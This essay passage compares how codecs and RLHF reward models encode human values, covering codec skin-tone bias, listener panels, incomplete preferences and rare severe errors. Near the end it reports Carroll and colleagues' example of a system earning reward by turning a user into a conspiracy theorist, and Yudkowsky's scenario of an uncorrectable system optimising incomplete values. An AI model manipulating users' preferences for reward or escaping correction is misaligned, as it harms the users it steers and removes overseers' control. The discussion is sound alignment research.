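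*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks for AI research also mostly cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Developers have no full set of tests for answers that call for tact or judgement.

### Showing uncertainty

The remaining remedy is to make the assistant's weak answers look weak, much as visible damage reveals a poor JPEG. Training can encourage this, for example by penalising the squared gap between the model's stated probability of being right and the result (1 if it was right, 0 if not). A model that is right 60 per cent of the time on some kind of question then receives a lower average penalty for stating 60 per cent (0.24) than for claiming certainty (0.40).

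Training for approval can instead reward overconfidence. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers because they sounded assertive. The squared penalty avoids this, but only on questions where the developer knows the right answer. The developer would have to test separately whether a model that learns honest confidence on those questions stays honest on the rest.

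A warning is also more useful when it shows which details may be wrong. Hofer and Böhme suggest recording in a file that a neural codec produced it, or adding a visible icon. Viewers would then know that some detail may be false, but not which one. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same limitation. JPEG's visible damage is worst where the picture has lost the most information, so viewers can see which parts are less reliable.

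A decoder that uses random numbers could show which parts of a picture are unreliable by reconstructing it several times and marking where the versions disagree. If a digit is a 6 in one version and a 5 in the next, the viewer knows not to trust it. Asking a language model the same question repeatedly can expose unreliable answers in a similar way. Both checks fail when the system makes the same mistake every time. Hofer and Böhme still found miscompressions when they changed CDC's random numbers, though they don't report whether the same false details came back.

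## Whose perception and whose purposes a measure serves

A perceptual measure summarises the judgements of particular people about particular material. The masking data that Watson and colleagues collected for images came from a single observer, and the viewers who rated pictures for the first test of SSIM were mostly male college students. A measure based on such judgements can fail for people whose senses differ, or who want the signal for a different purpose.

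### MP3's assumed listener

Jonathan Sterne (2006), in *The mp3 as cultural artifact*, argues that MP3 has an ideal listener built into it, someone with healthy hearing who isn't paying close attention. Sterne's example settings include headphones outdoors, a noisy dormitory and an office with a loud computer fan. A professional audio engineer could tell an MP3 from a CD, but the difference is much harder to hear in those places.

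The design clearly assumes healthy hearing, since the masking model exploits its limits. It is less clear that the engineers had distracted listeners in mind. The MPEG committee tested its codecs with expert listeners and hard-to-compress clips, and the masking calculation has no term for traffic noise or inattention. Sterne's account fits how people came to use MP3 better than how engineers tested it. It also fits low bit rates, where an encoder must leave some noise above the masking threshold and the result is acceptable only if the listener doesn't mind that noise.

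Sterne traces this research to AT&T's Bell Laboratories, which had looked since the 1910s for ways to fit more sound into telephone lines of limited capacity, so that AT&T could carry more calls without building more lines. Long before anyone applied such research to music, AT&T therefore had a commercial reason to study what callers would not miss.

*Measuring the Characteristics of "Expert" Listeners* reports that expert listeners on codec test panels typically have enhanced sensitivity, but differ in how sensitive they are to each type of artefact. Two expert panels could therefore rank the same codecs differently.

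### Listeners with hearing loss

An MP3 encoder hides noise beneath other sounds, so a person who hears those sounds differently may also hear the noise differently. In *Bit-rate reduced audio and hearing loss*, a mailing-list message, Lars Bramsløw of the hearing-aid maker Oticon gave reasons to expect either more audible noise or less. Some people hear low frequencies normally but have severe loss at high ones, and a hearing aid alters the balance between the two. This could unmask noise in the range they hear well. But an impaired ear usually separates sounds less sharply in frequency and time, so a codec that sounds perfect to people with normal hearing should also sound perfect to people with hearing loss.

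Bramsløw asked whether anyone had experience with coded audio and hearing loss. Alexander's reply, *Re: Bit-rate reduced audio and hearing loss*, mentioned a 2000 listening test by the German magazine *c't*. The person best at telling coded music from the originals had significant hearing loss above 8 kilohertz. This was one person in a magazine test, and Alexander didn't claim that the result carried scientific weight.

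In contrast, *Perceptual audio evaluation by hearing-impaired listeners* describes a small pilot study in which six people with mild to moderate hearing loss listened to music and speech with varying amounts of distortion. The results were contradictory, but the listeners seemed unable to detect the differences in quality. They may just have needed more practice, and the researchers later developed a step-by-step training procedure.

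The evidence for telephone speech is stronger. *Factors Affecting the Accessibility of Voice Telephony for People with Hearing Loss* (2021) reports four studies with 114 people who had hearing loss and 12 who didn't. Many phone networks transmit only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. With a range of about 50 to 7,000 hertz, people with hearing loss recognised more speech in a quiet room and found that listening took less effort. The codec's bit rate also affected how much speech they recognised within the narrower range, but affected only their ratings of quality within the wider one.

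An earlier study found no significant benefit from the wider range. Its participants listened through earphones instead of their own hearing aids, and it used codecs that are uncommon on mobile networks, so its results may not apply well to ordinary calls.

Engineers can design an automatic measure to account for hearing loss. Biberger and Ewert (2025), in *Towards predicting binaural audio quality in listeners with normal and impaired hearing*, extend a model they had already tested on six sets of quality ratings. They add a prediction of loudness, because many people with hearing loss perceive loudness differently. This is a first version, and one adjusted model may not be enough, since hearing loss varies widely from person to person.

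The qualities worth measuring may also differ for listeners with hearing loss. According to *The First Cadenza Challenge*, most research on the attributes of audio quality doesn't focus on hearing loss. It describes one study that did, in which 12 hearing-aid users listened to music and came up with 373 terms for its sound quality. In focus groups, they reduced the list to a few attributes, including clarity, distortion and harshness.

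### Skin tone in neural codecs

A codec can also treat the people in a picture unequally. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) first trained nine neural codecs on CelebA, a collection in which more than 70 per cent of the faces are white. They then tested the codecs, at rates that went below 0.1 bits per pixel, on a separate set of small face photographs labelled as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. Five of the codecs were variational autoencoders, a common design for learned compression, three were versions of the diffusion codec CDC, and one was HiFiC.

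The usual measures showed almost no difference between the groups. SSIM and PSNR (squared error on a decibel scale) were nearly the same for every group at a given bit rate, and LPIPS was slightly worse for African faces. But African faces became visibly lighter as the bit rate fell, while the other groups changed less.

Squared error can miss this because it ignores whether an error makes a pixel brighter or darker. Suppose that in one face, half the skin pixels come out 10 levels too bright and the other half 10 levels too dark, while in another face, every skin pixel comes out 10 levels too bright. Both have a mean squared error of 100, but only the second person looks lighter.

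SSIM does little better, because it hardly penalises a uniform change in brightness. That is reasonable for a photograph of boats, but someone who sees only a compressed image of a face cannot tell that it needs darkening.

Qiu and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to classify features of a face. One network identified skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and others identified the type of eyes, nose, lips and hair, and hair colour. At each bit rate, the researchers defined bias as

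bias = accuracy for the best group − accuracy for the worst group

If a classifier were right about 95 per cent of Caucasian faces and 60 per cent of African faces, with the other groups in between, the bias would be 35 percentage points. For skin type, an answer counted as wrong only if fewer than 5 per cent of the person's group had that type, so a face that changed from the darkest type to the second darkest would still count as correct.

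At low bit rates, accuracy on skin type fell sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the other groups. All nine codecs showed this trend to some degree. Bias also grew for hair type, again because of African faces, and for eye type, because of Asian faces. Bias stayed low for noses, lips and hair colour.

The diffusion codecs had the most bias for skin type and HiFiC the least, but the order was reversed for eye type. Someone who wants the least biased codec therefore has to decide which features matter most.

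### Separating the codec's bias from the classifier's

A low score from the classifier could mean that the codec changed the face, or that the classifier performs poorly on compressed pictures of that group. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues asked people to identify skin types in pictures of 60 African faces, both in the original and after compression by one of the autoencoders at about 0.02 bits per pixel. A hundred online participants labelled each set after training on examples of all six types.

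After compression, people were 32 per cent less able to identify the original skin type and tended to see the faces as lighter. The classifier's accuracy fell further than theirs, so its results probably overstate the damage.

Blur seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers blurred uncompressed photographs, the classifier assigned more than 30 per cent of African faces to skin types that are rare in that group. For the other groups, the figure was at most 6 per cent.

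The human check supports the claim that at least one codec really lightened African faces. It can't confirm the difference between groups, because the participants saw only African faces. They also didn't label blurred originals, which would have shown whether blur alone makes skin look lighter to people. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers used one classifier at every bit rate or trained a new one for each. A classifier trained on compressed pictures should classify blurred ones more accurately, so the training method affects how much of the fall in accuracy one can attribute to the codec.

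### What balanced training data changed

Qiu and colleagues tried two balanced training sets, and neither removed the bias, which suggests that having too few African faces in CelebA was not the only cause. FaceARG, which has roughly equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, reduced the bias of one codec at intermediate bit rates, but the bias still grew as the bit rate fell. FairFace, which balances seven groups, did not reduce the bias and in some cases made it worse, possibly because its faces appear at more varied angles.

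Qiu and colleagues also trained codecs on African faces alone. This reduced the bias of one codec but made no significant difference to the others. They suggest that a codec trained on a whole racial group fits the most common skin types in that group. In their test set, 58 per cent of African faces had the second-darkest type and 39 per cent the darkest.

A codec trained only on faces with the darkest skin type produced pictures that matched the originals better, but the classifier still labelled 30 per cent of these faces as type 3, three steps lighter. Separate codecs for each skin type would be hard to provide, because few face datasets are labelled by skin type and the encoder would need extra bits to record which codec it had used.

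A codec can affect groups unequally without any training data. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which JPEG compression harmed face recognition most for people with darker skin, wide noses, curly hair or monolid eyes.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) also measured recognition errors, with more mixed results. In one comparison, the software made the most errors on skin tone 8 of the ten-point Monk scale with every codec. Its error rates for that tone ranged from 4.79 per cent with WebP to 17.56 per cent with JPEG 2000. Error rates for the darkest tone, 10, were among the lowest. The order of difficulty was the same with a learned codec as with the older ones, and the learned codec neither added nor removed a bias.

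The two papers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Recognition software may correctly match a face whose skin has become lighter, even though a person would see the change.

### Choosing raters for a reward model

The choice of raters has a similar effect in RLHF. In the earlier example, giving the wrong dose of a medicine barely lowered an answer's score, because few raters knew the right dose. If the raters were pharmacists and 95 per cent of them preferred the right dose, the wrong dose would lower the score nearly 15 times as much.

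Pharmacists wouldn't be better raters for everything. They may find an answer clear that a patient would struggle to understand, so a reward model trained on their choices might undervalue plain language. The developer's choice of panel therefore determines which mistakes the reward model will be good at detecting.

Recruitment rules can unintentionally have the same effect. Qiu and colleagues accepted only participants fluent in English, which probably matters little for judging skin type. The same rule in RLHF would give the reward model almost no evidence about how natural an answer sounds in other languages.

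Raters' working conditions also matter. The same people would produce a different reward model if they had 3 minutes per answer, like the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, than if they worked in groups without a time limit.

### Signals with a different use

Some compressed signals have no human audience. *IoT-Based Bee Swarm Activity Acoustic Classification Using Deep Neural Networks* describes a system that records honeybees and sends the sound as MP3 to a server, where software classifies the swarm's activity. MP3 leaves out sounds that people can't hear, but the software might have been able to use them.

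When software analyzes a compressed image, the relevant test is whether it still gives the right answer. That can vary with the task, as Jacobellis and colleagues found with everyday photographs and chest X-rays. Their X-ray result covers automatic detection of only one disease, so it doesn't establish that severe JPEG compression is safe for medical images in general.

### PICO, a codec trained on people's actions

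*Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2021) describes a codec trained on what people do with pictures. The method, PICO (from "pragmatic compression"), aims to make users act on the compressed picture as they would have acted on the original, and the codec doesn't need to be told what the user's task is.

During data collection, the system randomly shows a user either the original or the compressed version of a picture and records what the user does. A neural network called the action discriminator takes the original picture and the user's action, and estimates the probability that the user saw the original.

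Suppose drivers in a game steer left at a certain bend 80 per cent of the time when they see the original picture, but only 30 per cent of the time with the compressed version. If a driver steers left, the probability that they saw the original is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73 per cent. If compression had no effect on steering, the probability would be 50 per cent. The action discriminator never receives the compressed picture, so it can't penalise a change in appearance that has no effect on what people do.

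Training the codec requires identifying which changes to the picture caused the change in behaviour. A second network therefore learns to make the same estimate from the original and compressed pictures, without using the action. Training then adjusts the codec to raise this second estimate.

Reddy and colleagues started with existing generative models to need less human data. Each model could produce one kind of picture from a list of features. PICO learned only which features to transmit, and the decoder filled in the others with random values that were plausible given the transmitted ones.

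They tested four kinds of picture, two of them with a second task:

| User's task | Preserved | Randomised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a handwritten digit | The number | Handwriting style |
| Choose cars that look worth less than $20,000 | Overall shape and sportiness | Paint and background |
| Say whether a car is dark or light | Colour | Pose and apparent price |
| Check whether a person's eyes are covered | Glasses | Face and hair colour |
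| Check whether a person's head is covered | Hats | Eyes and other details |

In the fourth setting, a racing game, PICO preserved the next bend and discarded the road farther ahead.

For the digits, cars and faces, the researchers measured how often people took the same action after seeing a compressed picture as after seeing the original. At low bit rates, PICO did much better than a codec that transmitted randomly chosen features from the same generative model. On digits, it also did better than a version trained to minimise differences between pixels. The researchers report that PICO's files were 2 to 4 times smaller than those of the methods they compared it with. Compared with JPEG at its lowest quality setting, PICO led to higher agreement for faces, about the same for digits and lower for cars.

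Twelve people played the racing game with 85 bits per frame, half of what the full set of features requires. They got much farther along the road than with randomly chosen features, and about as far as with no compression. The researchers had trained this codec on data from one pilot user, so in this simple game one driver's needs were a good guide to other drivers' needs.

PICO's results also depend on the generative model. The image of one yellow sports car was distorted even when the encoder transmitted every feature, because the model couldn't represent the car properly. More data about users' actions would not have corrected this, since PICO only selects from the model's existing features.

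### What actions leave out

PICO treats a person's reaction to the original as correct, even if it is mistaken. If shoppers tend to overestimate the price of sporty cars, PICO preserves the sportiness that misleads them. It also learns only from actions that the system records. A click shows that a car seemed affordable, but not whether the shopper would have noticed a dent.

A picture compressed for one purpose may badly mislead anyone who uses it for another. A picture compressed for a shopper can show a convincing car in the wrong colour, and a photograph compressed to check for glasses can show a different person's face. Both errors follow directly from the objective.

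In *PICO*, a shorter account of the method, Reddy (2021) suggests applying it to text. A good summary would let readers answer comprehension questions as accurately as people who had read the full document. Whoever writes the questions then determines what the summary has to contain.

For AI assistants, this criterion has an advantage over approval. If a persuasive but false summary leads its readers to decisions that readers of the full document wouldn't make, the action discriminator can detect the difference, even if the summary pleases its readers. But some people still have to read the full document, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

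### People as image compressors

In *Humans are still the best lossy image compressors* (2018), Bhown, Mukherjee and colleagues avoided choosing a distortion formula by having people do the compression. One person, the describer, looked at a photograph or sketch and typed instructions to another, the reconstructor, who tried to recreate the image with image-editing software. The describer could send links to pictures on the web and watch the work in progress. When the describer was satisfied, the researchers compressed the instructions and treated the result as the compressed image file. For a photograph of two giraffes, this file was 3.1 kilobytes, compared with 5.3 megabytes for the original.

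The researchers did this for 13 images. They also compressed each one to about the same size with WebP, an image format from Google, after first reducing its resolution. Online workers saw each result next to the original and rated it from 1 to 10, with 100 ratings per result. These are some of the average scores:

| Image | Human reconstruction | WebP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sketch of a wolf | 8.25 | 3.46 |
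| Train | 6.85 | 3.62 |
| Giraffes | 6.28 | 4.48 |
| Eiffel Tower | 5.98 | 5.77 |
| Rock wall | 4.41 | 4.85 |
| Face | 2.95 | 5.47 |

The human reconstructions scored higher on 10 of the 13 images, but by less than one point on five of them. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the reconstructor could start from any similar picture on the web, while WebP had only its own small file. The higher scores could therefore come from a better sense of what matters in a picture, access to a huge library of material, or both.

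Raters used a deliberately vague scale, from "completely unsatisfied" to "completely satisfied". IEEE Spectrum's *Forget JPEG, How Would a Person Compress a Picture?*, an article by members of the team, explains that they didn't want to define what makes a picture likeable. Most raters evidently didn't mind that the plants around the giraffes were botanically inaccurate, but a botanist might have, as might a biologist who identifies individual giraffes by their coat patterns.

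Raters did mind the differences in the face image, and they scored the reconstruction much lower than WebP's blurry version. The describer mentioned curly brown hair, a hooded sweatshirt and acne, but the reconstruction was clearly a different person. Even though the describer was a close friend of the person in the photograph, they couldn't put the difference into words.

This experiment shifts the value judgement to its participants. The describer chose which details to mention and decided when the result was good enough, and the raters then decided what would satisfy them. If the question had been "Could you recognise this person?" or "Is this the right species of grass?", the same reconstructions could have received very different scores.

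### The information bottleneck

There is also a purely mathematical way to make a code depend on its purpose. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in the late 1990s, has no distortion measure for the designer to supply. Instead, the designer names a variable Y that the compressed signal should help to predict. If X is the original and T its compressed version, the best code minimises

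I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about X, and the second is the number it provides about Y. A larger β makes it worth keeping more bits about X to predict Y well.

Suppose pictures of cars vary in three independent ways, each with two equally likely values: sporty or plain, dark or light, and in town or in the country. A complete description takes 3 bits. If Y is apparent price and depends only on sportiness, the sportiness bit predicts it perfectly, and with a large enough β the best code keeps only that bit. If Y is colour, the best code keeps the dark-or-light bit instead. PICO learned the same choices from shoppers and from people taking the colour survey.

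A distortion measure does appear in the solution, although nobody chose it directly. The best code has the same exponential form as in ordinary rate-distortion theory, with

ρ(x, t) = KL(P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|t))

The distortion is the penalty for predicting Y from the compressed version instead of the original. If two pictures both imply a 90 per cent chance that a car is expensive, giving them the same code adds no distortion, however different they look. If one implies 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, and they are equally common, sharing a code changes the prediction to 50 per cent for both. The distortion is then 0.53 bits for each.

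In Conklin's account of language models, Y would be the next word during initial training. During preference training, Y would be a rater's choice, so the code would depend on who the raters are.

The choice of Y replaces the choice of distortion measure and can be just as contentious. To prevent the damage that Qiu and colleagues found, a designer could make skin type part of Y, but would then have to choose a scale. Qiu and colleagues used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and they cite research that found it racially limited. A code that preserves those six types perfectly could still blur distinctions between the ten tones on the Monk scale.

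## Whether a distortion measure can express human values

Choosing a skin-type scale, a panel of raters or a pooling exponent involves a value judgement, which becomes part of the resulting measure, as the JPEG tables and VMAF show. A further claim is that a measure can represent a value somebody has stated, such as that losing a "not" is 50 times as bad as losing a "the". The most ambitious claim is that some measure could capture everything people value. Critics mostly object to this last claim, although concerns about fairness and rare disasters also limit which stated values an average can represent.

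A stated value is easiest to represent when it amounts to a rule of behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct a reward for any rule that names one action for each situation, by giving +1 for following the rule and −1 for anything else. A system that maximises this reward follows the rule exactly. But the designer has to know the right action in every situation beforehand, and with that knowledge would have little need for a reward function.

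### Shannon's premises

Shannon argued that any reasonable criterion of fidelity is an average of ρ(x, y) over the messages and outputs that a system produces. He assumed that:

- for any two systems, either one is better or they are equally good
- a very long sample of messages and outputs is almost certain to be typical of the source and system (the technical term is "ergodic")
- someone who observes a typical message and its output can give them a tentative score, which approaches the system's true quality as the sample gets longer

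The ranking assumption lets a single number, v, represent a system's quality. Shannon then took ρ to be the tentative score from a sample. As the sample gets longer, ρ almost always approaches v, so its average does too.

In this argument x is a whole long message, so ρ can depend on the entire transmission in any way. Training usually makes the much stronger assumption that each picture or answer can be scored separately and the scores averaged. Learned codecs and RLHF both do this, which leaves out any value that depends on how errors are spread across many pictures or answers.

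Reinforcement learning has its own version of Shannon's claim. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward, a single number that arrives at each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that this is true exactly when preferences between uncertain prospects meet five conditions:

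| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | A preference for A over B survives if both carry the same chance of turning into C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
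| Temporal indifference | Adding the same event before two prospects scales the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event |

Completeness is the same as Shannon's assumption that any two options can be ranked. Turning that ranking into a number also requires something like continuity. Suppose someone ranks assistants by the risk of death they cause and uses convenience only to break ties. This ranks every pair of assistants, but no single numerical score can reproduce the ranking, because no gain in convenience makes up for even the smallest increase in risk. A designer can only approximate the ranking, by giving the risk of death a very large weight.

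### Options that resist ranking

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people's preferences are complete. They imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better and still not consider them equal.

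*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the usual test for whether two options are equal when a person prefers neither, which is to improve one slightly. If the options were exactly equal, the person would now prefer the improved one. If the person still has no preference, Wang calls the options incommensurable. For example, a listener who can't choose between a muffled recording and a hissy one may still be unable to choose after an engineer removes a little of the hiss. Shannon's ranking assumption can therefore fail even for a codec.

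One of Wang's examples is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for affordability and 5 for architecture, Barcelona scores 5 and 8, and a small discount raises Lisbon's affordability to 8.5. The totals depend on the weights:

| Weight on affordability | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon with discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
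| 60% | 6.8 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 40% | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

With equal weights, the cities tie and the discount decides between them. For a traveller who finds all three weightings reasonable, however, the cities aren't tied, and the discount doesn't settle the choice. To build this into an AI agent, Wang suggests giving it several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent would prefer an option only if all the models agreed, and would otherwise report a hard choice. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single score. Someone would also have to decide which weights are reasonable.

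A system that has to act can pick an option without treating it as better than the others. The planning software in a self-driving car has to pick a path at every time step, and Wang accepts that handing every hard choice back to the driver would be dangerous. Wang also describes a study of how to allocate donated livers, in which one candidate policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. This policy gives a definite ranking for each liver, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty. A larger penalty shortens journeys but makes access less equal between regions. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, identified those that were worse than another policy in every respect, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

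Decision theorists also argue for complete rankings on the grounds that gaps make an agent exploitable. Suppose an agent has no preference between Barcelona and Lisbon, whether or not Lisbon is discounted. A trader could persuade it to swap discounted Lisbon for Barcelona, then Barcelona for Lisbon at full price, leaving it worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the agent can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

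In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that machines that make choices for people should recognise hard choices. She calls the options in such cases "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Choosing between having children and devoting oneself to a career might be one such case. Chang argues that nothing about the options themselves ever permits tossing a coin between them. Wang disagrees about minor cases and would pick between Lisbon and Barcelona at random.

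Even when neither option is better, forcing a ranking may do harm by taking the choice away from the person. Chang made a similar point in an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), comparing AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child has not made them. This is a good reason to stop a system from making such decisions for people. It is a weaker objection to training an adviser with a single score, because a reward model ranks answers rather than careers and can give its highest score to an answer that sets out both careers and leaves the decision to the user.

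That would require raters who reward such answers. It would also require more than records of what people choose, because, as Wang points out, an arbitrary pick looks the same in those records as a real preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider single scores adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Incommensurability is therefore mainly an argument against the claim that one score could capture everything people value.

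### Averages that hide a minority

Suppose 100 people use a codec, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority. Codec A has an error of 10 for everyone. Codec B has an error of 0 for the majority and 100 for the minority.

| Measure | Codec A | Codec B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over people | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the two groups' averages | 10 | 50 |
| Error for the worst-off group | 10 | 100 |

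The two codecs have the same ordinary average error, and B's would be lower if its error for the minority fell to 99. With the original errors, codec A has the lower weighted average if the minority counts for more than its one-tenth share of the total.

A worst-group objective counts only improvements for the worst-off group, until another group becomes the worst off. This can sacrifice a large gain for most people to prevent a small loss for the rest. If one codec has an error of 9.9 for everyone, and another has an error of 1 for a majority of 90 people and 10 for a minority of 10, the objective selects the first. Weighting the two groups equally would favour the second, with an average error of 5.5 rather than 9.9.

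A designer can apply group weights while still scoring each picture separately, by multiplying the errors in the minority's pictures. A worst-group objective can't be written as an average of separate picture scores. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one codec has an error of 10 for the first group and none for the second, while another codec does the reverse. An encoder that picks one of the codecs at random for each picture, with equal probability, gives both groups an average error of 5, so the worst group's error falls from 10 to 5. But under any average of separate picture scores, the mixture scores halfway between the two codecs, so if they score the same, the mixture is no improvement.

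The worst-group objective thus violates the independence condition. It is still compatible with Shannon's result, because his ρ can be defined over a whole transmission as the highest of the groups' average errors. The common practice of scoring pictures one at a time rules the objective out, but developers can instead compute each group's average error during training and minimise the highest, provided they know which group each picture belongs to.

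Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports ordinary weighted averages. It assumes that everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. If the system also respects every unanimous preference, its utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi favoured equal weights because he thought someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider each equally likely. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off group can reply that the coin toss between codecs is fairer than either codec alone, and that this is a good reason to give up the independence assumption.

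Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend different rules for different purposes. For judging whether content is harmful, they suggest choosing raters whom the harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it. When disagreement is severe, a developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That rule protects a small group that the majority overlooks, but it also lets one mistaken rater block a harmless answer.

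None of these rules can compensate for a poor measure of the underlying error. For example, squared error did not capture the lightening of African faces, so minimising the worst group's squared error would have changed very little.

### Rare, severe errors

An average can also hide one disaster among many good results. Suppose one assistant does 1 unit of harm in each of 1,000 answers, and another does 1,000 units in a single answer and none in the rest. Both average 1 unit per answer. Squaring the harm before averaging gives 1 for the first assistant and 1,000 for the second. Averaging only the worst 1 per cent of answers gives 1 and 100. A limit on how often an answer may do more than 100 units of harm could exclude the second assistant.

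A defender of averages can answer that if 1,000 units is a thousand times as bad as 1, the assistants are equally bad, and that anyone who feels the second is worse should give the larger harm a higher score. This reply works for many cases, and squaring the harm is one way to follow it. However, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the independence condition excludes some attitudes to risk, and cites the Allais paradox. In a common version of the paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No way of scoring the three amounts makes both choices maximise the average score. People disagree about whether making both choices is irrational.

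Shannon's assumption about long samples also fits rare errors poorly. If an assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in a million answers, a test of 1,000 answers has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. Testers would need about 3 million answers for a 95 per cent chance. If a mistake does irreversible harm, later correct answers can't offset it for the people affected.

Shannon's last step has a related gap, because it implicitly assumes that atypical samples are not bad enough to dominate the average. Suppose 999 samples in 1,000 score about 1 and the remaining one scores a million. Someone judging the system from almost any single sample would put its score at about 1, but the average is about 1,001.

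Testers can search for severe errors deliberately. The MPEG committee picked clips that were hard to compress, and AI developers can likewise look for prompts that provoke dangerous answers. Testers find severe errors much faster this way than by random sampling, but only the kinds that somebody thinks to look for.

### Answers without an original

An assistant often has no original to match, but some tasks provide a partial substitute, such as the source text for a translation or the full document for a summary. Arumugam and Van Roy, in their work on learning agents, used the best available action in place of the original. A developer could also define distortion as the distance to the nearest acceptable answer, so that many different answers would have zero distortion.

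Someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that raters in RLHF already make judgements of this kind. Developers ask them how well a response follows the instructions, or whether it is truthful or harmless, and the raters judge it by that standard, not by what would be best for their own lives. The standard partly serves the purpose of an original in compression, because the output is compared with it, but it is less specific. An original photograph specifies every pixel, while two raters can agree that an answer should be helpful and disagree about what would help.

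Without an original, developers also lack a simple way to find out what their measure has missed. An engineer who distrusts SSIM can compare the decoded picture with the original by eye, but a developer who distrusts a reward model has to consult other people or see what happens when users act on the answers.

This makes a complete measure harder to build and check, but a developer can still represent a stated value. For example, a rule against inventing citations can penalise every invented citation without specifying the ideal answer.

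### Preferences that change

Researchers can repeat a masking experiment and expect a similar result. Brandenburg observed that people learn to notice compression artefacts, but an encoder is not rewarded for changing its listeners. An AI system that learns from its users' reactions may be heavily rewarded for changing those users.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates this with a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at 100 points. Over ten steps, showing him a conspiracy theory every time earns −100 + 9 × 100, or 800 points. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's approval at each moment, this is its best policy whenever the interaction lasts longer than two steps.

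Fixing the reward at Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he already believes in them, however, the system will keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's current preferences, which could keep encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that the patient would have come to question.

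Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define alignment when preferences change. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing. They also note that if Bob had instead started out disliking exercise and come to love it, the scores could be identical, but many people would approve of the influence. The scores alone therefore don't show whether the system has helped Bob or manipulated him.

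They reply to this pessimism that people also lack a theory of how to help someone whose preferences change, yet usually manage to help each other in acceptable ways. An AI system might do so too without being optimal by any definition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that treating preferences as fixed is reasonable for short interactions with little wider social context. When preferences change through learning, a system could aim for what the person would want if better informed. This doesn't settle cases like Bob's, where each version of him might endorse his own preferences after reflection.

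A designer can still express a value about influence in the objective, for example by adding a penalty for steering users towards beliefs they initially reject. The penalty would also discourage some welcome persuasion, so the designer has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate before choosing the numbers.

### Leaving out one value

A small error in a photograph usually does little harm, but in the essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a small omission from an AI system's values could ruin the future. Suppose a very powerful system has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another system might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether either really happened.

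Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares getting human values almost right to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. It also describes a separate thesis, that human values can't be compressed into a few simple rules. Either thesis could be true without the other. Values could need a long description but tolerate small errors in it, like a photograph, or they could have a short description that a small error would ruin, like a phone number.

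Some of the content that codecs compress is fragile too. In the pictures that Hofer and Böhme compressed, a change to two digits made a number useless although the rest of the image looked fine. Most codec errors are harmless because brightness and texture tolerate small changes, and because a person who spots a serious error can often go back to the original. Yudkowsky's examples have neither safeguard. They also involve a system that optimises without limit and that nobody can correct, much like the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. A system that stays close to its starting behaviour has less opportunity to sacrifice what its objective omits. The argument is therefore an objection to letting a powerful system fully optimise an incomplete measure, and a weaker objection to using such a measure in a codec or for a limited amount of training.

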